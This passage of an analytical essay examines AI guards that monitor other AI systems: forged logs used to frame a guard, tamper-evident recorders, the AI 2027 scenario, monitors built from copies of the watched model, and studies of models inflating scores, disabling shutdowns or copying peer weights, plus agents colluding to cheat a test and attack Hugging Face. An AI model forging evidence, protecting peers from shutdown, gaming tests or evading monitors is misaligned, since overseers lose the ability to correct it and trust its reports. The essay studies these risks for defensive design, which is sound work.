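If nobody could overrule the guard, fake logs would achieve nothing, but operators with genuine proof that a powerful AI was corrupt would have no way to correct it. An off-switch lets them deal with a bad guard, but they may also remove a good one by mistake. They therefore have to choose between a guard that is exposed to their own errors and one whose flaws they can never fix.

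The solution would be a guard that is both corrigible and incorruptible. These properties don't contradict each other, just as a safe can open for its owner and stay shut for a thief. But the guard must be able to tell proper corrections from improper ones.

If the guard receives an order to suspend itself, it can check whether the order carries the right digital signatures and whether enough people have signed. These ordinary computer security checks stop a watched system from posing as an operator, but they don't help if the real operators sign in good faith because the system has shown them fake logs. To reject that order, the guard would have to judge that its operators are wrong.

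Giving the guard the power to cancel an order for its own removal would be dangerous. If operators ordered its removal because of logs that appeared to show misconduct, a sound guard would warn that the logs were fake, and a corrupt guard would give the same warning. If the warning is enough to cancel the order, nobody can ever remove a corrupt guard, but if it is not, operators deceived by fake logs can remove a sound one. A more intelligent guard might be better at recognising forgeries, but the operators could rely on its verdict only if they already trusted it, and the logs have given them reason not to.

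In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish what outside information a judgement requires from who may change a system's goals. They hold that people or institutions keep the authority to change goals even when machines do all the routine checking. On that view, the guard should obey a properly authorised order even if it calculates that the order is a mistake, though it could still record an objection, present its own evidence and impose a short delay. Such a guard resists outsiders and defers to its operators, which is probably as close as a designer can get to combining the two properties. But operators who follow the correct procedure can still misdirect it if their information is false, so its safety depends on how good their evidence is.

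### What the logs are worth

Suppose that 1% of guards are corrupt and that logs like these come to light for 80% of the corrupt ones. Suppose also that watched systems manage to fake equally convincing logs for 10% of sound guards. Out of 10,000 guards, 100 are corrupt, and 80 of those face genuine logs. Of the 9,900 sound guards, 990 face fake ones. The chance that an accused guard is corrupt is therefore

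80 / (80 + 990) ≈ 7%.

Operators who believed the logs would be wrong about 93% of the time, even though a corrupt guard is eight times as likely as a sound one to face such logs. Now suppose that watched systems can fake the logs for only 0.1% of sound guards, or about ten of them. The chance becomes

80 / (80 + 10) ≈ 89%.

The logs may be identical in the two cases, which differ only in how easily someone could have forged them. On these assumptions, the accusation is more likely true than false only if forgers succeed against fewer than about 0.8% of sound guards, or one in 124.

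Reading the logs more closely may not help. Li and colleagues prove that if two situations would leave exactly the same record, no monitor that reads only that record can tell them apart, and adding more monitors of the same record does not help. In their example, an invented reference in a scientific paper can have authors, a journal and a year like any other, and a reader can expose it only by looking for the cited work elsewhere. If a watched system that can fake one log can also fake thirty, thirty logs should convince the operators no more than one. The author in the earlier example could check a travel budget without trusting the agent because the fares came from the airlines. The operators also need evidence from a source that the watched system does not control.

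The 10% figure also depends on how the operators respond to incriminating logs, because acting on unverified logs may make them useless as evidence. If the operators suspend every guard that a log implicates, a watched system trying to remove its guard has an incentive to fake such logs. If it learned to fake them for 80% of sound guards, the logs would appear equally often for sound and corrupt guards, and the chance that an implicated guard is corrupt would be 1%, the same as before any log appeared.

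Even so, a 7% chance that the guard is corrupt can be a good reason to act. Suppose the operators can halt all changes to the servers while they investigate. At 7%, the halt is justified if leaving a corrupt guard in place would do more than about 13 times as much harm as the halt. At 89%, leaving it in place would need to do only slightly more harm than the halt. A company might reasonably stop routine software updates for an afternoon because of an accusation it thinks is false, but it would need far better evidence to shut down a hospital's systems.

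### Forgeries and accusations on record

Nobody has measured how often an AI can frame its guard, and no published case appears to involve a false accusation against an AI guard. However, AI systems have falsified records, and in at least one case an AI publicly attacked a human gatekeeper.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) summarises tests of seven leading models in which completing a task would lead to the shutdown of another AI. Nobody had told the models to protect the other AI, but some inflated its evaluation scores to keep it above the shutdown threshold. A false record of this kind could decide a guard's future, although here it favoured the other AI. A model that can raise a score can presumably lower one too, but the tests do not show whether any model would do so to remove a guard.

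The attack on a human gatekeeper happened in February 2026. As Willison (2026) described it at the time, an AI agent proposed a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on the social network X for signs of AI systems covertly pursuing their own goals. They found 698 incidents over five months that showed this behaviour or something close to it, and gave the matplotlib incident eight out of nine, the highest score any of them received.

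The agent did not get its code accepted, but it won some support. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. These comments generally appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's post, rather than where people had read Shambaugh's account or the full discussion on the project's page. The estimate is informal and comes from the person under attack, but it fits the arithmetic, since the readers who were most easily misled had only the accuser's record. Shambaugh also notes that checking every claim in such a post takes an impossible amount of work, whereas an AI can produce another post in minutes.

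The accusation may not have come from the AI itself. After the agent's anonymous operator came forward, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had written it while posing as an AI. Operators who receive logs offered as evidence against their guard face a similar uncertainty, because the logs may come from the watched system or from a colleague or competitor who is using that system.

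Many of the posts that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected contained screenshots, which people can doctor. Others contained links to conversations on the AI companies' own websites. The researchers consider the links much more reliable, because a user making an accusation cannot alter the linked conversation.

Operators could also ask the guard for its own account, but *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they should be careful with the answer. The researchers built 365 tasks in which an AI agent is shown correct work and then receives a message blaming that work for a later problem. The agent can't get the facts that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for more evidence. In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate for a fault. The agent finds no replacement and recognises that removing the certificate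 would disable secure connections to the site, but it removes the certificate anyway.

Agents built on 14 recent models damaged correct work at rates of up to 60%. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then act on it. Stronger models often damaged their work even after finding the evidence that supported it. None of the agents was a guard, and a developer could train a guard to be more stubborn. But a guard that behaved like these agents might respond to an accusation by reversing its own correct decisions before any operator had read the logs. A confession would also be poor evidence of guilt, since a sound guard might confess too. Mao and colleagues found that a separate check on the agent's actions, using signals from the benchmark, reduced the damage by 74%. A comparable check on a guard would have to run outside the guard.

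### What to do with an accused guard

The operators in the server case could suspend the guard, ignore the logs, or halt both systems until they know more. The table applies each policy to the 10,000 guards in the example and assumes that watched systems can fake logs against 10% of the sound guards.

| Response to the logs | Corrupt guards left in place | Sound guards out of service | Systems running with no guard | Systems halted |
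|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the guard | 20 | 990 | 1,070 | 0 |
| Ignore the logs | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halt both | 20 | 990 | 0 | 1,070 |

Suspending every accused guard leaves 1,070 systems unguarded in order to find 80 corrupt guards, which looks like a very bad policy unless the suspensions are short. Suppose each investigation takes one day and always reaches the right answer, and the company replaces every guard it finds to be corrupt. Over a year, ignoring the logs leaves the 100 corrupt guards in place for a total of 36,500 days. Suspending accused guards produces 1,070 unguarded days, plus 7,300 days in which the 20 corrupt guards that no log exposed stay in place, or about 8,400 days in all.

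That average would be reassuring if dangerous actions came at random, but a watched system that has forged the logs knows which day the guard will be out of service and can save its most dangerous action for that day. Suspending a guard is therefore a reasonable response to suspected faults, but a bad one to accusations from the system it watches.

Ignoring all accusations removes the incentive to forge them, and a company that is confident in its guards might prefer that. But it also leaves the 80 corrupt guards in place despite the evidence against them. Some watched systems will be honest, and they may notice a guard's misconduct before anyone else does. If their reports are ignored, the operators lose one of the few sources of information about a guard other than the guard itself.

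Halting both systems deals with the forger's motive more directly, because it stops the accuser as well as the guard. A watched system whose only goal is to get a blocked change through gains nothing by making an accusation. The policy fails if the accuser wants a stoppage, as a competitor might, and some systems cannot stop at all. An AI that balances an electricity grid needs a simpler backup to run the grid while both AIs are offline, and the company has to maintain and regularly test it.

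Halts also wear out people's patience, and the table shows about twelve false ones for every genuine one. Managers who have lost a day's work several times over forged logs will want to raise the threshold or abolish the rule. A watched system could accept a few stoppages to bring that about. The company can discourage this by permanently shutting down any system proven to have forged evidence. It should not apply the same penalty to honest mistakes, because watched systems would then risk being shut down for revealing real misconduct by a guard.

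Another approach is to let any one operator make the guard block more actions, but require several to agree before it allows more. The watched system then has to mislead several operators to gain anything, while a single operator who notices something wrong can still act immediately. This rule works only if the company has decided what the servers do when the guard is out of service. If they accept every change, suspending the guard loosens control and should need several signatures. One person can safely order the suspension if the servers accept no changes during it, because that tightens control.

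The asymmetry also has drawbacks. Suppose there are five operators, and each has a 2% chance in any month of ordering a halt for a bad reason, such as panic, a grudge or a threat. The chance that at least one does so is almost 10% a month, or roughly one needless halt every ten months. Restrictions will also tend to accumulate, because adding one takes a single signature and removing it takes several. If the restrictions make the servers unusable, employees will look for ways to bypass the guard.

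None of these rules makes the logs more informative. For that, the company needs records that the watched system cannot write to. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) observes that in groups of AI agents "the record is produced by the suspects". It proposes recorders that are not AI agents, placed at points an agent must pass through to act, for example to call a tool, message another agent or write to memory. Each recorder numbers its entries in sequence and signs them with a key that the agents cannot reach.

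The numbering matters in the server case because ordinary tamper-proof logs show that nobody has changed the entries, but not that every entry is there. The accusation that the guard deleted its records would therefore remain open. When entries are numbered, a deletion leaves a gap in the sequence. If the guard approved a dangerous change, the recorder has its own copy of the approval. If the sequence is complete and contains no such approval, the watched system's logs are almost certainly fake. Either way, the operators can settle the matter without deciding which of the two AIs to trust.

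But somebody may corrupt the recorder. Sardianos and colleagues accept that a dishonest recorder cannot be defeated from within a single organisation's systems, and propose comparing records kept by separate organisations. Suppose a watched system has a 3% chance of corrupting each of two recorders, and genuine misconduct still shows up in the records 80% of the time. If the chances of corruption are independent, the system will corrupt both recorders about 0.09% of the time, and the probability that an accused guard is corrupt rises to about 90%. If both recorders run the same faulty software, so that whoever can corrupt one can corrupt the other, that probability is only 21%.

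A company that adopted the design in *HANSARD* would have to pay for extra equipment and let outsiders keep records of its internal work. The recorders would miss anything the agents did through channels nobody had thought to cover, and they would copy false readings from a sensor that somebody had tampered with. Still, a recorder only has to copy, number and sign. It does not have to judge whether a change is dangerous or an operator is honest, so its makers can test it far more thoroughly than they can test a guard. The design therefore moves the problem but also makes it easier, contrary to the objection.

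### The vote in *AI 2027*

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, people argue over evidence that they cannot verify. A company called OpenBrain relies on an AI called Agent-4 for most of its research, and an older, weaker model called Agent-3 monitors it. Agent-4 performs better on some safety research when staff add random noise to its workings, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also detect ideas about deception and takeover during unrelated tasks. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and each anomaly could have an innocent explanation.

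An oversight committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The worried researchers argue that continuing could end in an AI takeover. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The story has two endings, one in which the committee votes six to four to continue and one in which it votes six to four to slow down. The evidence is the same in both, but the members weigh it differently against the drawbacks of stopping, and public pressure helps tip the vote to slow down.

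Here the accused is the watched system, not the guard. But Agent-4 also runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so the committee is partly deciding about a guard. To make the story match the server case, suppose Agent-4 had given the committee logs showing that Agent-3 invented the warnings. According to the scenario, Agent-4 could probably break into the servers it runs on and control what the staff see. If so, it could produce such logs whether or not they were true, and the committee should give them almost no weight. The warnings about Agent-4 would be better evidence, despite the false alarms, as long as Agent-4 did not help make the probes.

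In the ending where work continues, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then builds a successor, Agent-5, which ensures that the committee often sees reassuring evidence and never sees alarming evidence. Its most effective forgery is a tool for reading an AI's internal workings. The tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. The arithmetic for accusations also applies to reassurance, so a clean report from a tool that the suspect built is very weak evidence about the suspect, however well the tool performs in tests.

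The committee that votes to slow down gets better evidence from Agent-4 itself. In AI 2027's account, researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them from one another and ask each the same questions about its earlier research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated to explain, but when the researchers press them on details, they can no longer coordinate and they contradict one another. The researchers also check Agent-4's earlier statements with a new AI lie detector, trained on lies they have already caught it telling. They conclude that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries it planned to use to make its successor loyal to itself, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The operators in the server case could likewise question separate copies of the watched system about how it obtained the logs. The copies could agree by reporting what happened, but to agree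 on a lie they would need to have prepared a story that covers every question.

This may be harder to do with a real system. Honest models also make mistakes and contradict one another, and Mao and colleagues' results suggest that some would accept a false version of events if a questioner pressed them. A very capable forger might anticipate the questions. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, changed this part of the plot in a later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). There, OpenBrain's discovery that Agent-4 is disloyal no longer leads simply to a shutdown. OpenBrain also has two competitors only one month behind, so it would lose more by pausing.

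*AI 2027* is better evidence about organisations than about machines, since the behaviour of an AI like Agent-4 had to be imagined. Officials in the story agree to create an emergency shutdown system for data centres "where anything suspicious is detected". Two months later there are plenty of suspicious findings, and people respond by holding meetings. People will probably reinterpret a rule that requires a very drastic step on very slight evidence when the time comes to apply it. In the first ending, the public also remembers earlier warnings about AI disasters that never happened, and dismisses people who warn about Agent-5. People might be more likely to follow a rule for an accused guard if its first step were small, such as a halt of a few hours, and more disruptive steps required independent records.

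### Operators who mean harm

Everything so far assumes that the operators want to know whether the logs are true. An operator who wants to remove the guard for other reasons may welcome the logs whether or not they are true, because they provide an excuse. Better records would not change that operator's mind, though they might later be evidence that helps convict the operator.

Yoshua Bengio, whose Scientist AI could serve as a guard, told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantees he is working towards cover what an AI does of its own accord, but not its misuse by people. Somebody who wanted AI to replace humanity "could just remove the guardrail", and a small group might use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship. Bengio now considers such a seizure of power probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he thinks he has found a technical way to prevent that loss of control.

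In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the same problem arises soon after the committee's success. Once OpenBrain has more transparent AI systems, the question is which humans those systems will obey, and whether they will obey any order. Some leaders begin to fantasise about taking over the world. A few executives and security staff could secretly instruct the AI systems to be loyal to them, and those systems could pass that loyalty on to their successors. So people who were right about the disputed evidence may still be unsafe to leave in charge of the guard.

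An obedient guard might even erase records that could expose its operators. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) placed AI agents in a simulated company where a chief executive ordered them to delete messages about fraud and about violence against a whistleblower. In some responses the agent refused or tried to get help, but in others it deleted the messages, sometimes after clearly reasoning about the crimes they revealed.

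Designers can reduce this danger by building a guard that refuses to approve harmful actions or to destroy evidence, but still allows its operators to switch it off. Malicious operators would then have to remove it openly, and a recorder held by another organisation would show who did so and when. This may deter an employee who fears prosecution, but it will not deter people who expect to control the courts.

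Letting the guard resist removal by operators it judges to be malicious would give the watched system a new use for forged logs. The system could use them to convince the guard that its operators are corrupt, as well as to discredit the guard. If 1% of operating teams are malicious, and the chances of genuine and fake evidence are the same as in the first example, a guard that believed such logs would be wrong about 93% of the time. In those cases, it would be defying honest operators as they tried to correct it.

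Malicious operators are a problem for every solution to alignment, because even a perfectly aligned AI is dangerous in the hands of makers who intend harm. The danger they pose therefore does not show that a guard merely moves the alignment problem. Bengio suggests political remedies. Countries would agree to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another, and no single party would decide how to use the AI.

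On a smaller scale, a company could require signatures from a regulator and an outside auditor before anyone removes the guard. Malicious executives would then need accomplices in other institutions, and a watched system that forged logs would have to deceive people with no stake in the changes the guard had blocked. However, the company might have to keep a faulty guard for days while the signatories examined the evidence. The arrangement would also depend on the signatories being independent, and a government that appointed both could undermine that.

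## Guards that are fooled by the systems they watch, or side with them

Even honest operators with sound records rely on the guard to notice dangerous actions, because they seldom look at anything it has approved. According to the objection's third premise, a guard that does not depend on its operators must by itself resist being fooled or recruited. In practice, a guard that answers to operators must do the same in every case it doesn't refer to them.

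A guard may let a dangerous action through because it cannot tell what is wrong with the action (a gap in ability), or because it can tell but does not report it (a gap in loyalty). A gap in loyalty might come from a goal the guard picked up in training, or just from training that rewarded it for raising few alarms.

Operators see an approval and no report whether a guard has been fooled or has sided with the system it watches. Greater capability or more information can keep a guard from being fooled, but neither makes it loyal, and a more capable guard may be better at finding innocent-sounding reasons for its approvals.

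By planting dangerous actions themselves, operators can sometimes tell whether a guard is being fooled or is siding with the system it watches. Suppose they plant 200 similar actions and attribute 100 to an ordinary program and 100 to an AI like the guard. If the guard catches 90 of the program's but only 60 of the AI's, a lack of ability would not explain the difference. However, a guard that recognises the test can behave well throughout, so unequal scores are stronger evidence of disloyalty than equal scores are of loyalty.

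### A small monitor or a large one

Yoshua Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies now choose between two kinds of monitor, neither of them good enough. One is a small neural network trained on labelled examples to predict a particular harm. If it is less intelligent than the agent it watches, the agent may find a loophole. The other is a full-scale language model, which can close that gap in intelligence but doubles the cost. Because it comes out of the same kind of training as the agent, it may also side with the agent, and Bengio compares it to a prison guard whom the prisoners might corrupt.

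The choice is probably less stark than that, because a small network trained to recognise one kind of harm may do so better than a much larger general model. Bengio expects the guard he wants to build to need less computing power than the agent, since it specialises in predicting harm. He objects to the large monitor because nobody has shown that it is honest, though it may be.

Bengio is blunter, calling the case "hopeless" when a guard's opponent is determined to get past it. Neural networks always make some mistakes, and a system that learns how the guard responds can, in principle, find one.

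This argument is convincing if the opponent can search for as long as it likes, but an opponent with limited time may not find a flaw in time to use it. Suppose the guard wrongly approves one in 1,000 dangerous actions. A system that chooses its action blindly, and that the operators shut down for good after one failure, has a 0.1% chance of success. A system that could rehearse in private would need about 1,000 tries on average to find an action that works, and would then succeed at its first real attempt. A guard's safety therefore depends heavily on how much the watched system can learn about the guard's decisions.

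Bengio's answer is to keep the agent from learning to exploit the guard's mistakes, because an agent that has learned to do so is much harder to guard against. A developer who trains both the agent and the guard can avoid training the agent towards actions that the guard judges unreliably. In his Scientist AI design, the same network does both jobs, proposing actions and predicting their harm.

That helps only those who control both the guard and the agent. It doesn't help a company that rents its agent from another developer, or a world guard facing rival AIs that strangers have built in secret. It also moves part of the burden from the guard to the agent's training, and someone has to show that the training worked. This partly brings the alignment problem back, but the developer has to show only that the agent doesn't exploit the guard's errors, which is less than showing that it pursues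 everything its makers intend. If that smaller property is easier to obtain and verify, Bengio's proposal reduces the alignment problem to an easier one.

### A model that monitors its own copies

The obvious way to make a monitor as capable as the system it watches is to use the same model for both. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, said that Anthropic had more or less decided to do this with Claude Mythos after finding it better at the job than the other models it tried. Wiblin saw a contradiction in trusting Mythos to watch itself if Anthropic doesn't trust Mythos. Bengio agreed, and added that the danger grows once companies use AI for AI research, since a deceptive model could hide flaws in its successors' code.

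Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, shows why a capable monitor is appealing. The model is very good at software engineering and cybersecurity, which also makes it better at working around restrictions, and Anthropic's staff use it extensively as an autonomous agent. The company estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. The company's defences include automated monitoring after the fact, systems that block some actions, and AI-assisted code review.

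Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released and did not believe it had dangerous, coherent goals. It had, however, seen a willingness to misbehave in order to finish difficult tasks. A copy that only reviews the work has no such task to finish, so it might well report what the working copy did under pressure, even though both had the same training.

But if a model misbehaves because of a stable goal that every copy shares, the copy reviewing its work has the same reason to hide the misbehaviour. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle decide that it must avoid getting caught, and so behave well for many months after release. It thinks this very unlikely for its earlier models, but it gives their record less weight in judging Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than usual. Neither good behaviour nor a clean report from a second copy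 would rule out such a goal.

Wiblin would rather have a guard built very differently, even if it were much less intelligent. As an invented example, suppose a guard that is a copy of the system it watches misses 5% of dangerous actions when it reports honestly. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that it shares the goal behind those actions and reports none of them. Its chance of letting a dangerous action through is then 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.05), or 24%. An independent guard that misses 30% does slightly worse. The independent guard is safer only if the chance of a shared goal is above about 26%.

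A company can also use both guards and block whatever either one flags. If the weaker guard's misses are independent of the copy's, only 0.24 × 0.30, or about 7%, of dangerous actions get past both. But the company will get more false alarms, because either guard can raise one.

The copy's honesty may be harder to establish with newer models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Mythos 5.1 was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false when it judged the falsehoods fairly harmless. This is a drawback in a guard, because its operators need accurate information about small matters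 to notice serious problems.

The processes around a monitor can also fail. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

### Errors that guards share

The 7% figure holds only if the two guards make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that they will. It introduces a measure of how similar two language models are, based on how much their mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce.

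The allowance matters because accurate models often agree even when their errors are unrelated. Two guards that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with unrelated errors, will agree 82% of the time, including the 1% of cases in which both are wrong. If they agree 95% of the time, both must be wrong in 7.5% of cases, so the second guard errs in three quarters of the cases where the first does. A company that looked only at the 90% accuracy would expect the second guard to catch most of the first guard's errors, but it would catch only a quarter of them.

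The study found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, and that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable. The second result is more troubling for a company choosing a guard. It suggests that the best guard from one developer and the best agent from another may be less independent than they seem. It also means that progress can reduce the number of errors while making the rest harder for another AI to find.

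This evidence comes from mistakes on test questions, and dangerous actions may be different. A guard can also miss a flaw in a plan without any bad intentions, because it would have made the same mistake itself. That is a gap in ability, even if the guard's approval looks like favouritism. The remedy is to choose guards partly for how differently they fail from the systems they watch, even if the most different guard isn't the most accurate.

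### Models that protect other models

Some models appear to notice what they should report but withhold it. A research project at Berkeley and Santa Cruz produced the earlier account of models that inflated another AI's evaluation scores to save it from shutdown. Fortune (2026) covered the project's first version, which tested seven models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* extends the tests to eight, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

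The supplement to a follow-up study, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the design. Each model works as an agent at a fictional company and reads a stored memory about another agent, its "peer". The memory describes trust games the two have played, which are unrelated to the model's work. A cooperative peer has a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a mixed one 5.2, and an uncooperative one 2.1. The model then gets an ordinary office task. In one scenario, it grades the peer's financial results, which deserve a C, and under the company's rules a C means shutdown. In another, it can edit the setting that enforces shutdowns. In a third, it moves files off a server that the company is about to wipe. The peer's weights, the numbers that make up its trained network, are too old to qualify for the move.

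All eight models protected the peer by introducing errors into their work, disabling the shutdown process, or copying the peer's weights to another server. The rate varied by condition, with a maximum of 99%. Models protected cooperative peers more, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative.

An inflated score could be an honest error, because judges favour models like themselves. In one scenario, the researchers told some models that the company would review their decisions and told others that nobody was monitoring them. Honest errors should be equally common in both groups, but models feigned compliance when they expected monitoring and protected the peer when they did not. Together with the tampering, this suggests a lack of loyalty rather than honest error.

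It is less clear why the models do this. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio suspects that they absorbed the human habit of protecting others like oneself when they learned to imitate human text. He finds the behavior hard to explain as a means to another goal, since it is not obvious what a model gains by saving another model. A blog post from Duke University (2026) offers the same explanation and adds that safety training against causing harm may have spread to the "harm" of deleting a working AI. A more ordinary possibility is that the models are reluctant to destroy anything valuable, as a careful employee would be.

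The follow-up's design includes a control in which a database of customer transactions replaces the peer's weights. If models rescue the database just as readily, loyalty to other AIs has little to do with why they copy weights. Other variations remove the instruction that encourages the agent to plan and act on its own, add explicit orders to comply with company policy, or make the peer a model from a different family. The last variation is the most useful for anyone choosing a guard, because if models protect only their own family, a company can buy a guard from another family.

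The remedy also depends on the explanation. A model that objects to destruction might cooperate if the company archived the weights, so that a shutdown destroyed nothing, but archiving them might not change the behavior of a model that is imitating human solidarity.

Peer-preservation is a particular problem for the rule that permanently shuts down a watched system after one catch that the operators uphold. The severity of the penalty makes the rule effective, but it also gives such a guard a reason to protect its peer. On the earlier numbers, the rule kept the long-run chance of a successful attack at 14.5%. Suppose the guard knows the rule and doesn't report half of the dangerous actions it notices. The watched system then succeeds if the guard misses its action (10%), notices it but doesn't report it (45%), or reports it to operators who wrongly overrule the report (about 2%). This raises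 the chance of a successful attack to 57%.

*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* proposes removing the names of the supervised models from everything the supervising model reads, to hide their identities from it. This is easy to do, and it should work against loyalty that depends on a label. It will work less well if the guard can recognise a copy of itself by its style. A company could also have the guard describe what happened and let a fixed rule or people decide the consequences, although a guard that has learned the rule can still predict what its description will lead to.

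### The agents nobody told to cooperate

The peer-preservation tests used fictional companies and invented memories, but in July 2026 a far larger group of AI agents helped one another without anyone staging it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a target program using a specified weakness. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into this way, which the test's makers had not intended. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

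*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents had been trying to do. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI working with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

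An AI analyst sorted the reasons written down by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
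| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help peers or the group | 21 |

Most of the agents were trying to cheat on a test. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for using the wrong method, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had not included such a check. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. Nothing in the record resembles a plan to escape human control, but the agents still did a great deal of damage.

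The agents also usually shared discoveries that were of no clear use for their own tasks, although only 21 of the 100 gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, occasionally after other agents had pressed them to. The investigators noticed no free-riding. One researcher said OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of this generosity.

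None of these agents was a guard, but many saw wrongdoing and could have reported it. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the group, but none did. If 1,200 agents had decided independently, each with a 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would report it would be about six in a million. So either each agent's chance was far lower than 1%, or something the agents had in common kept them quiet.

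Some agents said they stayed silent because reporting was not their job, and others because they saw no way to do it. These reasons are more encouraging than the silence itself, because neither would apply to a guard whose whole job is to report and which has a channel for doing so. But some agents took their concerns to the other agents instead and treated the group as the proper authority, which would make a guard useless.

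The group did sometimes restrain its members. One agent refused to take part in the attack. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but a third vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the email was never sent. The agent that cast the veto had itself found the stolen credentials that first got the group into Hugging Face. An AI that enforces one limit may ignore a more important one, so a guard's good conduct in one kind of case is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

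The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading in their investigation to an AI analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents they were investigating. The analyst often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewing the case suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the agent had the other agents' approval.

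The investigators caught no analyst lying, but they could not rule it out. They saw plenty of ordinary errors, so the lenient summaries may reflect poor judgement rather than solidarity. Human investigators would have made fewer mistakes but could not have finished in the time. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered and agreed its seven questions with the investigators beforehand. It could remove confidential material from the report, and it had already cut off access to the internal model responsible for about 95% of the activity, so nobody could question that model. The findings about motives are the best available, but they rest largely on statements from a copy of one of the models under investigation.

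### Whether many different AIs would collude

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that using many guards of different kinds will fail once the systems are advanced enough. For example, one AI might design machines and another check the designs, each with its own secret goal. The designer could commit itself to sharing whatever it gains with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify that commitment by examining how the designer works, it has a reason to approve the design, even though the two want different things and have never communicated. People can't take part in such a bargain because they can't verify the commitments.

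The engineer Eric Drexler had argued the opposite in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He held that collusion is easy for a few similar systems that can communicate freely, but fragile among many systems with different knowledge, abilities and roles, because a single honest answer can expose the rest. If each guard has a 90% chance of going along with a deception and they decide independently, ten guards will all go along 35% of the time, and fifty will do so about 0.5% of the time. If the fifty are copies that always decide alike, the chance that they all go along is still 90%.

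The two positions need different things to be true, and OpenAI's agents met some of the conditions by accident.

| Condition | What Yudkowsky's argument needs | What Drexler's reply needs | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Systems can coordinate despite limits on communication | Developers can restrict communication | Agents opened a channel that OpenAI had not authorised |
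| Reasons to cooperate | A bargain that each side can verify | Different aims and no dependable bargain | Most wanted to fool the same scorer, and many helped for nothing |
| Similarity | None, if the systems are advanced enough | Real differences in training, knowledge and role | About 95% were copies of one model |
| Exposure | No system gains by reporting | At least one reports, and people can check the report | No agent alerted a human |

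The incident does not refute Drexler, because the agents were about as similar to one another as agents can be. It does not confirm Yudkowsky either, because his argument concerns systems capable enough to verify one another's commitments, which nobody can do today by inspecting a trained network. The agents cooperated without a bargain, which is simpler than either account, and the peer-preservation tests suggest that some models will protect another model that has treated them badly. If models help one another for nothing in return, then preventing them from making dependable bargains gives less protection than Drexler's reply assumes.

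His case is still the stronger one for guards that companies could build now, provided the guards really do differ from one another. The finding that capable models increasingly make the same mistakes suggests this diversity won't come about by itself. Companies would have to ensure it by using guards with different training, giving them different evidence, and testing how often they fail together. They would also need to check what informers tell them, because a system rewarded for exposing others has a reason to invent offences. A scheme that depends on informers therefore needs the same independent records that protect a guard against forged logs.

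### Looking inside the guard

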